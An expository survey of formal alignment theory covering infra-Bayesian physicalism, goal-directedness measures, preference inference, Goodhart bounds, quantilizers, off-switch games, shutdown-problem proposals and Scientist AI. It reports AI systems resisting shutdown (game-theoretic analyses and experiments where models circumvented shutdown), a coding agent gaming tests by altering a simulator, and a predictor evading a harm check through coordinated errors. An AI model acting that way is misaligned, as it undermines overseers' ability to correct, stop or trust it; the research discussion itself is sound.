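AIXI's hypotheses predict its own percepts, so they need a bridge rule to get from the laws of physics to the pixels of its camera. Kosoy and Appel (2021), in *Infra-Bayesian Physicalism*, argue that such an agent gives its own viewpoint a privileged place in the universe. For example, a towel thrown over the camera turns every pixel black. The hypothesis "physics changes whenever every pixel is black" is only slightly longer than ordinary physics plus a bridge rule, so AIXI has to give it non-negligible probability. Stated in terms of particles, the hypothesis would be much longer, because a covered camera is a complicated arrangement of particles with no special role in nature. AIXI also takes its own existence for granted, so it gains nothing from theories of how it came to exist.

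Kosoy and Appel's hypotheses have no bridge rules. Each one describes two things jointly:

- **Physics:** the possible histories of the universe, in whatever terms the hypothesis uses, such as particles or fields.
- **Computations:** the possible outputs of every program. An agent is uncertain about these because it hasn't run most programs.

A hypothesis can connect physical facts to the outputs of programs. One example is the hypothesis that the number on a certain screen is the output of a certain program. Like other infra-Bayesian hypotheses, it is a set of probability distributions, and the agent prepares for the worst case.

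The theory's central idea is a test for whether the universe is running a program. It is running the program if the physical world would look different had the program's output been different. Suppose a program outputs 0 or 1, and a hypothesis gives the physical outcomes $x$ probabilities $\phi_0(x)$ in the first case and $\phi_1(x)$ in the second. Kosoy and Appel prove that, under this hypothesis, the probability that the program is running is at least

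$$d(\phi_0, \phi_1) = \tfrac{1}{2}\sum_x |\phi_0(x) - \phi_1(x)|.$$

For example, a lamp in the greenhouse might be lit with probability 0.9 if the program outputs 1 and 0.2 if it outputs 0. The distance is then 0.7, so the program is running with probability at least 0.7. In the remaining 0.3, the lamp would do the same thing whatever the output. If the lamp always matched the output, the program would certainly be running.

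An operation called the bridge transform extends this test to all programs at once. It adds to each hypothesis a set $\alpha$ of possible combinations of outputs, representing what the physical world reveals about those outputs. The transform allows a probability distribution only if we can replace the actual outputs with any others in $\alpha$ and the original hypothesis still allows the result. This wouldn't work with ordinary Bayesian hypotheses. They leave no room for a program to return anything but its actual output, so the transform would imply that more or less every program is always running.

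The agent finds itself in the universe by applying the test to its own source code, which takes its past observations as input and returns an action. On AXRP, Kosoy gave the example of an agent checking whether a hypothesis predicts that it will see a red room. The agent imagines that its code, given a red room as input, returns "lift the left hand", and then imagines that it returns "lift the right hand" instead. If the universe differs between the two cases, it is running the code on that input, so the hypothesis predicts a red room.

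The number of copies doesn't matter in this theory. Kosoy doubts that this number is well defined, since a computer that calculates every byte twice to catch errors could count as one copy or two. The agent counts a choice as its own only if the choice follows from a continuous series of real memories. If someone runs its code with invented memories, it treats the result as part of the outside world. Otherwise it could never trust its memory enough to learn from it. Kosoy and Appel prove that their theory agrees with the usual one in ordinary environments where nobody simulates the agent, but they don't prove how quickly a physicalist agent would learn.

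The agent's goal also depends only on which programs are running and what they output, so it has the same meaning under every physical theory, unlike the diamond-maximiser's goal. A physicalist diamond-maximiser would start from some theory of physics in which "diamond" has a definition, and would try to make the universe run that theory's calculations for a world full of diamonds. However, it would value a simulated diamond as much as a real one.

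### The monotonicity principle

The theory also restricts what an agent can want. Under the monotonicity principle, the universe running more programs can never make an outcome worse.

This follows from the test, which can show that a program is running but never that it isn't. Any description of the world might leave out finer details, and those details might include another program. Even a theory of quantum fields can't exclude smaller structures that encode suffering people. If an agent wanted some program not to run, the program would still run in the worst case whatever the agent did, so the preference could never affect the agent's choices.

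Kosoy illustrated the principle with an agent that cares only about the experiences of being in a red room and being in a green one. If $u$ is its utility, the principle requires

$$u(\text{neither}) \le u(\text{red}) \le u(\text{both}) \quad\text{and}\quad u(\text{neither}) \le u(\text{green}) \le u(\text{both}).$$

The agent can prefer the green room to the red one. But even if the red room is a torture chamber, being there can't be worse for the agent than not existing. The agent also can't object to another copy of itself being in the red room while it is in the green one.

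Under the principle, the destruction of everything is always the worst outcome, but people can imagine lives worse than no life at all, and would want an AI to prevent a simulation of torture. A selfish agent must also rank its own death as the worst outcome. Kosoy and Appel note that this makes it harder to get the agent to accept being shut down.

They suggest several responses. People may not be perfect physicalists, in which case the theory needs an extension for agents that privilege their own viewpoint. The mathematics may also be wrong. One could assume that a program isn't running unless the hypothesis shows that it is, but then a more detailed description of the world could contradict a rougher one, which they expect to interfere with learning. An agent that can't be certain what follows death might give some weight to an afterlife, and so not rank death last. Or we could accept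 the principle.

Kosoy and Appel also argue that the practical harm might be small. An AI with a user's goal in this form would choose wrongly if it could only destroy everything or allow something even worse, but by then something would already have gone terribly wrong. It might also create several separate worlds, some good and some bad, though it would usually have no reason to. Kosoy later called the principle the strongest objection to the theory, and has since reported a "seemingly satisfactory solution".

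### Measuring goal-directedness

Once we know which programs the universe is running, we still have to identify the agents among them. Kosoy (2023), in *The Learning-Theoretic Agenda*, proposes a measure of how goal-directed a policy $\pi$ is. In simplified form, one version of its score is

$$g(\pi) = \max_U \Big( \log_2 \frac{1}{\Pr[\text{a random policy does at least as well as } \pi \text{ at } U]} - K(U) \Big),$$

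where $U$ ranges over utility functions and $K(U)$ is the length in bits of the shortest program for $U$. The random policies come from a simplicity prior. The full measure also searches for the prior beliefs that best explain the policy, and counts their length too.

The first term is large when few policies do as well as the one being scored. If only one random policy in $2^{300}$ wins as many games as a certain chess program, and it takes 100 bits to define winning at chess, the program scores at least 200. The second term penalises contrived goals. Every policy is perfect at the goal "do exactly what this policy does", but defining that goal takes about as many bits as defining the policy, so that goal gives a score of about zero.

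Kosoy slightly prefers a version that replaces the first term with the length of the shortest policy that does as well. A rock does nothing, so its policy is very short, and it can't score much whatever goal we attribute to it.

A commenter on *The Learning-Theoretic Agenda* pointed out that some powerful agents would also score badly. A program that finds the best action by brute force needs only a definition of its goal and a short search procedure. The shortest policy that does as well is therefore at most slightly longer than the goal's definition, and this small difference gives the program a low score. Kosoy agreed and expects a realistic version of the measure to count computing time as well as length.

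The utility function with the highest score is the natural candidate for what the agent wants, but it may not be unique. Kosoy conjectured that if a policy is perfectly optimal for two utility functions, they can differ only by a change of scale and starting point around each possible history. After another commenter asked about changes to utility in situations the agent never reaches, Kosoy acknowledged that the conjecture was false as stated, since one can change the utility of whatever follows an action the agent never takes. A weaker version might still be true.

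### From PreDCA to physicalist superimitation

PreDCA stands for "precursor detection, classification and assistance". A precursor is an agent that could have prevented the AI's code from ever running by following some other policy. This includes the AI's programmers but not agents that the AI builds later. If a hypothesis contains a precursor that is clearly not a human, an animal or an earlier AI, the AI discards that hypothesis as a probable malign simulation. It then pursues a combination of the human precursors' utility functions.

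Kosoy later revised the plan and named it physicalist superimitation, because the AI takes on a person's goals and pursues them better than the person does. For a single user, the steps are roughly as follows:

1. For each hypothesis about the universe, use the bridge transform to find which programs are running.
2. Use the measure of goal-directedness to find which of those programs are agents.
3. Identify the user from cause and effect. When the AI starts, the user reads everything it prints on a terminal, and it watches the user through a camera. No other agent has such a close two-way connection with it.
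4. Infer the user's utility function from the user as they were before the AI began to affect them.
5. Combine the results from different hypotheses and choose the actions that do best by the combined utility function.

The fourth step uses only the user's past, so the AI gains nothing by changing what the user likes. This addresses the hard problem of wireheading.

The protocol is still informal, and Kosoy lists several gaps. The definition of a precursor fails if a hypothesis assumes that the programmers build the AI, because supposing that they don't would contradict the hypothesis. Kosoy suggests also considering slightly vaguer hypotheses that leave this open. She had no concrete plan for building PreDCA's classifier, which must distinguish humans from hostile simulators. A simulator might also arrange its simulation so that a hostile agent takes the user's place. Kosoy hopes to prove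 that an AI and a user who see the same things and start from similar assumptions will reach compatible beliefs. The AI would then believe in such a simulation only if the user should believe in it too.

PreDCA is also not corrigible in the usual sense. Once the AI is confident that it has identified the right people, it defers to them only as far as their inferred utility function requires. If that inference is wrong, they may be unable to correct it.

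Another objection is that people don't have utility functions. Kosoy replies that anyone who calls an AI "aligned" already assumes that people have more or less definite values. She compares these values to the Sun's centre of mass, which is useful in astronomy even though nobody can say exactly which particles belong to the Sun. If a person is better described as several agents, the theory may need extending, or the agents may cooperate well enough to count as one.

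### MetaEthical.AI

June Ku's MetaEthical.AI (2019) starts from the brain. Ku assumes unlimited computing power and a complete, detailed causal model of the world, including the brains of the adult humans in it. The goal is then defined in steps that partly parallel Kosoy's:

1. For each brain, consider the decision algorithms whose steps correspond to the brain's own causal processes.
2. Choose the algorithm that best compresses the brain's behaviour while also being charitable, meaning that it makes the person as rational as possible.
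3. Work out what the algorithm's internal states refer to, starting with sense data and building up through logical and causal relations.
4. Find the standards by which the person decides what to value, and work out what those standards imply.
5. Combine the results for different people into one utility function for the AI.

Kosoy has to find the people among everything the universe computes, whereas Ku's causal model already includes their brains. Ku's fourth step resembles coherent extrapolated volition, but it is meant to take the rules of extrapolation from the person's own standards. Nobody has a causal model of even one human brain in the detail that Ku's definition requires.

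### One gardener, three explanations

In *Occam's Razor is Insufficient to Infer the Preferences of Irrational Agents* (2018), Stuart Armstrong and Sören Mindermann identified a basic difficulty for plans like these. They split any explanation of a person's behaviour into a reward function, which describes what the person wants, and a planner, which describes how the person turns those wants into actions, including any mistakes. Many different pairs of reward function and planner produce exactly the same behaviour.

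Suppose a gardener runs the heater on frosty nights, except on Fridays, and leaves it off on mild nights.

| Explanation | What she wants | How she chooses | What an AI serving her would do |
|---|---|---|---|
| Forgetful | Live seedlings and little wasted fuel | Well, except that she forgets on Fridays | Heat on every frosty night |
| Flawless | Heat on frosty nights, but not on Fridays | She always does what she wants most | Leave the heater off on frosty Fridays |
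| Always mistaken | The opposite of everything she does | She always does what she wants least | Heat only on mild nights and frosty Fridays |

Watching her for longer doesn't help, because the three explanations predict the same behavior every night. Even knowing what she would do in every imaginable situation doesn't help, because the explanation that she is flawless and the one that she is always mistaken can both be adjusted to fit any policy.

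Simplicity alone is not enough to pick out the right explanation. Suppose the shortest description of her policy takes 410 bits. Anyone with a complete explanation of her behaviour can reproduce the policy from it, so no complete explanation can be much shorter. The explanation that she is flawless takes those 410 bits plus a few to say that she wants to do exactly this and does what she wants. The explanation that she is always mistaken takes a few more, to reverse both parts. Armstrong and Mindermann prove in general that such explanations are within a fixed number of bits of the simplest possible one.

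The forgetful explanation could well be longer, because it specifies which of her actions are mistakes, and her behaviour doesn't reveal that. If it is 20 bits longer than the flawless explanation, a simplicity prior gives it about a millionth as much weight. Armstrong and Mindermann conclude that an AI also needs normative assumptions about what counts as a preference and what counts as an error, and that it can't get these from observing behaviour.

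### How far the added assumptions help

Kosoy disagrees that behaviour alone is never enough to attribute a utility function. Her measure doesn't look for the simplest explanation overall. It looks for a short goal that is hard to achieve as well as the person does. Suppose that matching the gardener's results with seedlings and fuel takes a policy of at least 400 bits, that defining this goal takes 100 bits, and that describing the Friday exception takes 10. In the version of the measure that uses the length of the shortest policy, the scores are roughly:

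| Goal attributed to her | Shortest policy that does as well | Length of the goal | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Live seedlings and little wasted fuel | 400 | 100 | 300 |
| The same, but with no heating on Fridays | 410 | 110 | 300 |
| Exactly what she does | 410 | 410 | 0 |
| The opposite of what she does | about 0 | 410 | −410 |

The measure rejects the most extreme explanations of a person's behavior, such as that she wants the opposite of everything she does. If that were true, any policy would do as well as hers. The measure can reject these explanations because it assumes that agents are good at getting what they want, which is a normative assumption of the kind Armstrong and Mindermann require.

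But the first two goals tie, because the Friday exception adds 10 bits both to her goal and to the shortest policy that does as well as hers. The measure therefore doesn't distinguish forgetting the heater on Fridays from wanting it off, and an AI has to know which is true to do better than she does.

*The Learning-Theoretic Agenda* describes a similar limit. Kosoy expects the inference to be exact only as the score goes to infinity, but a policy with an infinite score is already optimal, so the AI would have nothing to improve. For ordinary people, errors in the inferred goal might cancel out the benefit of pursuing it more effectively. One of her suggestions is to give the AI the same kind of mind as the user but a faster computer, so that it can run calculations the user couldn't. This would help with mistakes that come from too little thinking, such as a badly planned watering schedule,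 but forgetting the heater may not be a mistake of that kind.

Kosoy also argues that irrational behaviour is not part of a person's basic preferences, because people often change it when they learn about it. The gardener might run the heater if someone reminded her on a Friday, which most people would take as good evidence that she had forgotten. But her response to a reminder is part of her policy, so the theorem still applies, and a goal of "no heating on Fridays unless someone reminds me" would explain it equally well. To treat her response as evidence of a mistake, the AI has to assume that what people do after a reminder shows what they wanted all along.

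Kosoy and Ku both use evidence beyond outward behaviour, and the theorem does not address such evidence. In Kosoy's theory, a person's policy may include some of their private thinking, described as instructions to an internal computer and the results it returns. Ku requires the chosen algorithm to match the brain's causal processes. If the gardener's brain forms the intention to run the heater every frosty night but loses that intention during choir practice on Fridays, an algorithm with a stored preference against Friday heating doesn't match. Comparing algorithms with her brain's processes therefore gives an AI evidence for forgetfulness that her actions alone don't provide.

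Even a complete map of the brain doesn't show which parts are preferences and which are errors. Ku's principle of charity helps distinguish them, and it would count against an algorithm that always does what it wants least. Too much charity, however, would treat real mistakes as preferences, since the most charitable view of any act is that the person was right to do it. The definition has to set the weight of charity relative to compression and fit with the brain, and different weights could give the AI a different goal.

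Armstrong later developed a research agenda for combining a person's preferences into a utility function. According to the Future of Life Institute's *Synthesizing a human's preferences into a utility function with Stuart Armstrong*, the AI does most of the work of inferring preferences, but people have to supply the right assumptions and definitions. A complete formal goal would have to include those assumptions from the start.

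## How much a complete goal must contain, and designs that do without one

A complete formal goal must contain more than assumptions about preferences and errors. In *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe*, Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy (2026) study how much information such a goal needs. They prove that, under certain conditions, a very capable AI whose goal contains too little information will do worse than an AI that knows nothing.

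### Goodhart's law

Their result formalizes Goodhart's law, the principle that a measure becomes unreliable once someone tries hard to push it up. Suppose the greenhouse controller has 1,000 possible plans and ranks them by the reading each will produce on its plant-health sensor. For 999 plans the reading is accurate, and their true values are spread evenly from 0 to 10. The last plan rewires the sensor to read 100 and lets the seedlings die, so its true value is 0. The controller examines a random sample of the plans and carries out the one with the highest reading.

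| Plans examined | Chance of finding the rewiring plan | Average true value |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.1% | 5.0 |
| 10 | 1% | 9.0 |
| 31 | 3.1% | 9.4 |
| 100 | 10% | 8.9 |
| 500 | 50% | 5.0 |
| 1,000 | 100% | 0 |

Examining more plans helps until the controller reaches about 31, and after that it does harm. The turning point depends on how many bad plans there are, which a designer wouldn't know.

In *Take Goodhart Seriously*, Maier, Maier and David (2025) argue that nobody can locate this point in advance for a general-purpose AI, so developers need a principled limit on optimisation. They expect the written objective to differ from what the developers want, and the trained system to depart from the written objective because training uses limited data and computing power. For example, a program meant to recognise insects may learn to look for foliage. They consider it plausible that, under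 strong optimisation, the true value will by default fall as the measured value rises. This is partly an argument from ignorance, since a gap nobody can describe could also be harmless.

### A lower bound on the written goal

In Marklund and colleagues' model, a designer's true reward function $r^*$ gives every outcome a number between −1 and 1. The AI maximises a written function $\hat{r}$ instead. Both functions are "consequentialist", meaning they depend only on the outcome, not on how the AI brought it about. The AI learns how its environment works and chooses the policy with the highest expected $\hat{r}$.

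The definition of catastrophe uses two baselines. The contemporary value, $V_0$, is the highest expected true reward of any policy chosen without information about the environment or the designer's preferences. For example, a robot controlled by an untrained neural network falls over and lies there, which is useless but does little harm. The primordial value, $\bar{V}$, is the expected true reward when an AI that knows the environment maximises an objective chosen without information about the environment or the designer's preferences. For example, a superintelligent robot that maximised a random function of its camera images might rearrange the world beyond recognition.

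An expected true reward below the safety threshold $V^\dagger$ counts as catastrophic. The threshold can be anywhere from $\bar{V} + \bar{\sigma}/2$ to $V_0$, where $\bar{\sigma}$ is the standard deviation of the true reward in the second case.

The attainability of an outcome is the highest probability with which an AI that knows its environment could bring that outcome about, averaged over the environments it might be in. Let $p$ be the greatest attainability of any outcome. Marklund and colleagues' first theorem says that if the AI's expected true reward is at least $V^\dagger$, then

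$$I(r^*;\hat{r}) \;\ge\; \frac{1}{p}\; D\big(V^\dagger \,\big\|\, \bar{V} + \bar{\sigma}/2\big),$$

where $D(a \,\|\, b) = a\log_2\frac{a}{b} + (1-a)\log_2\frac{1-a}{1-b}$. The left side is the mutual information between the true and written functions. A designer who describes the goal in a message of fixed length needs at least that many bits.

A special case shows where the formula comes from. Suppose 1% of outcomes are good, with a reward of 1, and the rest have a reward of 0. The outcomes are divided at random into a billion groups, and the AI can reach only the outcomes in one group. It will choose whichever of these $\hat{r}$ ranks highest. For an average reward of 0.5, the top-ranked outcome has to be good half the time instead of 1% of the time, which takes about 2.3 bits of information per group. The designer has to provide this information for all billion groups because they don't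 know which one the AI will be able to reach.

The table shows the bound for a threshold of 0.5 and a greatest attainability of one in a billion, with two values of the baseline $\bar{V} + \bar{\sigma}/2$.

| Baseline | Divergence $D$ | Information the goal needs |
|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 2.3 bits | 2.3 billion bits, or 0.3 gigabytes |
| $2^{-1000}$ | 499 bits | 499 billion bits, or 62 gigabytes |

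Either amount would fit on a memory card, but all of it has to be information about what the designer wants. A choice between two options supplies at most one bit, so a designer who taught the AI through such choices would have to make at least 2.3 billion of them to supply the first amount.

Marklund and colleagues start from much larger figures and conclude that a complete goal would need a prohibitive amount of information. Their example is a coding agent that maintains the software for an electricity grid. Its objective depends on the number of power cuts and on whether its code passes tests in a simulator. Most power cuts are protective shutdowns, so the agent loosens the safety limits that trigger them, then alters the simulator so that the code still passes. The designer could forbid this after someone noticed it, but there are too many possible failures to list in advance. In this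 example, an outcome is a complete record of future prompts, data and logs. Marklund and colleagues estimate that describing one outcome might take terabytes and that the goal might have to cover millions or billions of outcomes.

However, the divergence depends on how rare safe outcomes are, not on how long each one takes to describe. If one record in 100 were safe, less than 7 bits would be enough to identify a safe one, even if every record filled a terabyte. Safe records may well be extremely rare, since most possible records are noise, but the estimate of terabytes holds only if they are rarer than one in $2^{1{,}000{,}000{,}000{,}000}$. The theorem doesn't establish whether any real goal requires a prohibitive amount of information.

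### Outcomes that resemble each other

The first theorem assumes that the true rewards of different outcomes are independent. Learning that people like a world with live seedlings would then tell us nothing about whether they like a world that differs only in the position of a leaf. Human preferences aren't like this, and Marklund and colleagues acknowledge the limitation.

Their second theorem allows some generalisation by grouping outcomes into cells. Outcomes in the same cell share one reward, and the rewards for different cells are independent. The bound has the same form, but $p$ is now the greatest attainability of a whole cell. They argue that this changes little, because in a deterministic world a cell whose outcomes are all attainable or all unattainable is no easier to reach than any single outcome in it.

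Suppose instead that a cell contains a billion outcomes, and that each is attainable with a probability of one in a billion, independently of the rest. The AI can then reach the cell about 63% of the time. With the baseline of 0.01, this lowers the bound from 2.3 billion bits to less than 4. A cell such as "the seedlings live and little else changes" is probably closer to this case, because an AI that can't bring about one version of it can usually bring about another. The designer would still need a definition of the cell that holds up under optimisation, which is what Wentworth means by a true name.

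### Goals that refer to actual people

Marklund and colleagues also assume that, given the true reward function, the written one doesn't depend on the environment. This assumption suits an objective fixed in advance, such as a list or a trained scoring function, but not a goal such as "whatever this person would conclude after long reflection". The text of that goal is short, but how it ranks outcomes depends on the person, who is part of the environment.

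The bound on the length of the message therefore doesn't apply, because it assumes that everything $\hat{r}$ contains about $r^*$ came through the designer's message, and here most of it comes from the person. This is an inference from the theorem's assumptions. Marklund and colleagues don't make this argument, but they suggest that an AI could learn what the designer wants directly from the environment.

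Treating an outcome as a whole history of the world, people included, might restore the assumption, because the rule "score each history by what the person in it would conclude" is then the same in every environment. But if that rule is good, histories whose people would reach similar conclusions have similar true rewards, so those rewards aren't independent.

Avoiding the bound doesn't make an indirect goal safe. If QACI's formula located the wrong data, its AI would maximise something unrelated to what anyone wants, which is the situation the primordial value describes.

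### Limiting the optimisation

Designers who can't write a good enough goal could build an AI that pursues its goal less hard. Marklund and colleagues' third theorem, which they call Goldilocks' law, supports this. Let $P_0$ give equal probability to each of the best uninformed policies, and let $\hat{f}(\pi)$ be the expected written reward of policy $\pi$. The limited AI chooses $\pi$ with a probability proportional to

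$$P_0(\pi)\, e^{\lambda \hat{f}(\pi)},$$

where $\lambda$ is the strength of optimisation. At $\lambda = 0$ the AI ignores the goal. If two policies score 1 and 0, it chooses the first 73% of the time at $\lambda = 1$ and almost always at $\lambda = 10$.

For any budget of information above zero, the theorem guarantees that there is a goal within the budget and a value of $\lambda$ that together beat the contemporary value. It requires only that some of the best uninformed policies may really be better than others. The proof shows that the true reward starts to rise as $\lambda$ increases from zero, but not how far it will rise or when it will start to fall. Developers already limit optimisation in similar ways, for example by keeping a language model close to its original version during later training.

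Marklund and colleagues also cite the quantilizer, which Jessica Taylor proposed in 2016. A quantilizer starts with a base distribution over actions, such as the actions a person might take, and ranks them by estimated utility. It then picks at random from the top fraction $q$ instead of taking the best. With $q = 0.1$ and all 1,000 greenhouse plans equally likely, it picks from the 100 plans with the highest readings. It rewires the sensor 1% of the time, and the average true value is 9.4.

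No action becomes more than $1/q$ times as likely as it was in the base distribution, so the expected harm is at most $1/q$ times the expected harm of acting from that distribution. This holds for every way of measuring harm, including ones the designer never considered. The design requires little theory of agency, only a source of ordinary actions and a rough way to rank them, though the ranking still depends on counterfactuals about what each action would do.

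The main objection is that the guarantee gets weaker as the quantilizer gets more useful. If only one human plan in a million would cure a disease, finding one reliably requires a $q$ of about one in a million, and harmful plans can then become a million times as likely. Repetition also weakens the guarantee. Ten separate decisions with $q = 0.1$ can make a harmful sequence up to $10^{10}$ times as likely as under the base distribution.

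### Assistance games

In an assistance game, the AI tries to maximise a person's utility without knowing what that utility is, so it has to learn about it from what the person does. In *The Off-Switch Game*, Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues (2016) used a simple version to study when an AI would let someone switch it off. The AI can act at once, switch itself off, or propose the action and let the person decide.

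Neth (2025), in *Off-Switching Not Guaranteed*, presents an example from the computer scientist Stuart Russell. An assistant is considering booking an expensive hotel for Alice, and thinks the booking's utility to her is equally likely to be anything from −40 to 60. Booking without asking has an expected utility of 10, and doing nothing has a utility of 0. If the assistant asks, Alice has a 60% chance of approving, in which case the average utility is 30, and otherwise she refuses and the utility is 0. Asking therefore has an expected utility of 0.6 × 30 = 18, so the assistant asks.

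Hadfield-Menell and colleagues proved that if a person always chooses correctly, an AI does at least as well by leaving the decision to her as by acting or switching itself off. It does strictly better if it thinks the action might help but might also harm. The AI benefits because her decision gives it information about her utility. If it expected shutdown to be random, it would gain nothing by allowing it.

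The incentive shrinks as the AI becomes more certain. Suppose the assistant is sure that the hotel is worth 10 to Alice. Asking is also worth 10 if she never makes mistakes, so the assistant is indifferent. But if she would wrongly refuse 5% of the time, asking is worth 9.5, and the assistant books without asking. An AI with a complete list of what is good would be in the same position. An AI with an indirect goal might be unsure what its formula recommends, but it would have a reason to accept shutdown only if it took people's wish to stop it as evidence of what the formula recommends.

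Neth shows that even an uncertain AI may refuse to defer. Suppose the assistant thinks the hotel's utility is between −10 and 90, and Alice's answer is misleading with probability $\varepsilon$. Asking is then worth

$$0.9(1-\varepsilon)\cdot 45 \;+\; 0.1\,\varepsilon\cdot(-5) \;=\; 40.5 - 41\varepsilon.$$

Booking at once is worth 40, so if the error rate $\varepsilon$ is above about 1.2%, the assistant books without asking. In the first example, where it was much less sure, it would still ask at error rates up to about 31%. It might also hear her answer and ignore it. Neth concludes that deference depends on the AI's prior over people's preferences. That prior may be as hard to write correctly as the preferences themselves, and assistance games were supposed to avoid the need to write preferences down.

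*The Partially Observable Off-Switch Game* (2024) shows that when a person and an AI have different information, the AI may avoid shutdown instead of deferring to the person, even if the person is rational and both want the same outcome.

Assistance games take their theory of agency from standard decision theory. The AI maximises expected utility, updates by Bayes' rule and models the person as an approximately rational agent. Neth objects that a real AI is a physical system whose updating can go wrong, and that an AI that knows this may sometimes be right to reject free information. Armstrong and Mindermann's theorem also applies to assistance games, so the designer has to specify how people's choices reflect what they want.

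### Corrigibility and the shutdown problem

Corrigibility is meant to cover cases where the AI has the wrong idea of what people want. As Thorstad (2026), in *Revisiting the shutdown problem*, summarises the original definition by Nate Soares and colleagues (2015), a corrigible agent:

- tolerates or helps its programmers' attempts to change it or turn it off;
- doesn't manipulate or deceive them;
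- tends to repair safety measures, such as a shutdown button, if they break;
- preserves the programmers' ability to correct it as it develops.

Soares and colleagues tried to add these properties to an ordinary utility function. According to Hadfield-Menell and colleagues, this work produced, at best, an agent that is indifferent between disabling its off switch and switching itself off.

The philosopher Elliott Thornley's *The shutdown problem* (2024) studies the narrower problem of designing an agent that shuts down when someone presses a button, neither prevents nor causes the pressing, and otherwise pursues its goals competently. One of its theorems concerns an agent that cares about the results of influencing the button but not about the act itself. Such an agent will reliably prevent the pressing if it prefers what it expects to happen when nobody presses the button, and will press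 the button itself if it prefers what it expects to happen when the button is pressed. The theorem assumes, among other things, that the agent's preferences are transitive and that it plans by working backwards from its later choices.

Thorstad doubts that this makes dangerous AI systems hard to shut down. His dog would rather eat what it finds on the pavement, but drops it when told to. An agent that cares about people's wishes could similarly prefer to keep running until someone asks it to stop. The request would also be evidence that carrying on is dangerous. This reply assumes that the agent cares about people's wishes and understands them well enough, but corrigibility is supposed to make those properties unnecessary.

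Experiments give some support to both sides. Jeremy Schlatter and colleagues gave thirteen language models a series of mathematics problems and warned them partway through that asking for the next problem would trigger a shutdown. Three 2025 models, OpenAI's o3 and GPT-5 and xAI's Grok 4, got around the shutdown in 88% to 95% of runs. Instructing the models to allow shutdown reduced the rate to 2% or less for the OpenAI models, but only to 72% for Grok 4. A team at Google DeepMind later eliminated the behaviour in three models by explaining how to comply. Thorstad points out that nothing harmful was at stake in the task.

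Thornley proposes giving up the assumption that preferences are complete. An agent with complete preferences either prefers one of any two options or considers them exactly equal, and if they are equal, the slightest improvement to one makes the agent prefer it. Thornley's agent has preferences only between histories in which it runs for the same length of time. It has no preference between a short history and a long one, however much better either becomes, so no single utility function can represent its preferences.

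Suppose someone wants to shut down a controller that cares only about growing seedlings. Resisting takes enough effort to cost it one seedling.

| Action | Runs for one day | Runs for two days | Expected seedlings |
|---|---|---|---|
| Allow shutdown | 10 seedlings (probability 0.9) | 30 seedlings (probability 0.1) | 12 |
| Resist | 9 seedlings (probability 0.1) | 29 seedlings (probability 0.9) | 27 |

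A controller that maximises the expected number of seedlings resists shutdown. Thornley's agent compares the actions separately for each length of time, and allowing shutdown is better by one seedling in both columns. It therefore allows shutdown, provided that it also won't sacrifice anything to shift probability between histories it has no preference between. The same argument works if the controller has the wrong goal, such as a certain voltage on a sensor, so the designer doesn't need to write a good goal.

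Carissa Cullen and colleagues (2026) trained simple agents to behave this way in small grid worlds, where they collect coins and can press a button to prolong the game. The agents learned to vary the length of the game at random while collecting nearly as many coins as each length allowed. Thorstad's main objection is that such agents perform worse than ordinary ones. If a short game offers one coin and a long one offers 1,000, an agent that chooses between them at random collects about 500 on average, while an ordinary agent collects 1,000.

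The design rests on a behavioural view of agency, in which a preference is just a reliable pattern of choice. It leaves open whether a successor built by the agent would resist shutdown on the agent's behalf. Thornley replies that an exact copy would have the same preferences and would be the easiest successor to make. But an agent that wants to improve itself has reasons to build something other than a copy, and the tiling results assume a utility function, which this agent doesn't have.

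### A predictor with no stake in the outcome

The last design is intended not to be an agent. *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (Bengio, Cohen and colleagues, 2025) proposed "Scientist AI", a system that explains the world and answers questions but doesn't pursue goals. *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor* (Bengio, Richardson and colleagues, 2026) gives a formal argument for the safety of Scientist AI's central part, the predictor.

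The system first rewrites its sources as statements that are true or false. An article claiming that a medicine works becomes "this author claimed on this date that the medicine works". The system records a statement as a plain fact only if it comes from a direct measurement, a proof or a completed calculation. The predictor can then treat people's goals and lies as evidence to explain, instead of learning to imitate them.

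Training moves the predictor towards the Bayesian posterior, which is the probabilities that follow from a prior and these statements. The training must be "consequence-invariant", meaning that it never selects a predictor for the effects of its answers. A developer would break this rule by rewarding forecasts that users liked or that led to higher sales.

Before releasing an answer, the system uses the predictor to estimate how much releasing it would raise the log-odds of harm. If the chance of harm is 1% with the answer and 0.1% without it, the rise is about 2.3 in natural logarithms. The system withholds the answer if the rise is above a fixed threshold.

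A predictor could get past this check by underestimating harm in a coordinated way across many questions. Suppose this takes wrong answers to 40 questions, and a randomly chosen predictor has a 1/10 chance of getting each one wrong in the required direction. If the errors are independent, only one predictor in $10^{40}$ is dangerous. Training does not reward predictors for being dangerous, so it should not favor the dangerous ones. Bengio and colleagues prove that the probability of ending up with a dangerous predictor is small, given assumptions about how training behaves and how rare such predictors are.

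The rarity assumption is the main point to question, because errors in a neural network aren't independent. A single internal mechanism, such as a hidden goal, could produce all 40 errors. Demski's worry that a short addition could make almost any program treacherous applies here too. Consequence-invariant training removes one reason for such a mechanism to develop, but it doesn't show that the mechanism is rare among predictors that fit the data well.

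Bengio and colleagues use a theory of agency mainly to decide what their design should leave out. They treat a system as a potential agent if something selected its outputs for their effects. They don't claim to cover harm from honest mistakes or from people who misuse the predictor, and they leave open how to build the program that rewrites the sources. Any agency a task requires has to come from separate code around the predictor.

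They measure safety against the posterior, not the truth. Christiano argues that beings in another universe could control part of the weight in a simplicity prior. If they did, the posterior would contain their false predictions, and an honest predictor would report them. The check for harm would use the same posterior, so it could miss these false predictions.

Predictions can also influence the events they describe, as when a forecast changes the result of an election. Bengio and colleagues suggested asking the predictor what would happen if it did not exist or had no effect on the world. To answer, the predictor would need a way to evaluate counterfactuals about its own outputs, just as an embedded agent does to compare its actions.

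## Whether the two should be pursued together

Quantilizers, Thornley's agents and Scientist AI are attempts to do without a complete goal. QACI needs a complete goal and several pieces of theory that nobody has finished. Researchers disagree about whether to begin with the goal or the theory, and some would pursue only the theory or put most of their effort elsewhere.

### Starting from the goal

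In *Orthogonal's Formal-Goal Alignment theory of change* (2023), Leake says Orthogonal plans by "backchaining", which means finding an at least remotely plausible story in which the world survives advanced AI and then working backwards to find how to get there. Orthogonal's story requires a formal goal and an AI that takes such a goal as input, so research that helps with neither can wait. Leake gives "what is the shape of human values?" and "what does GPT4 want?" as examples of questions that may waste researchers' time.

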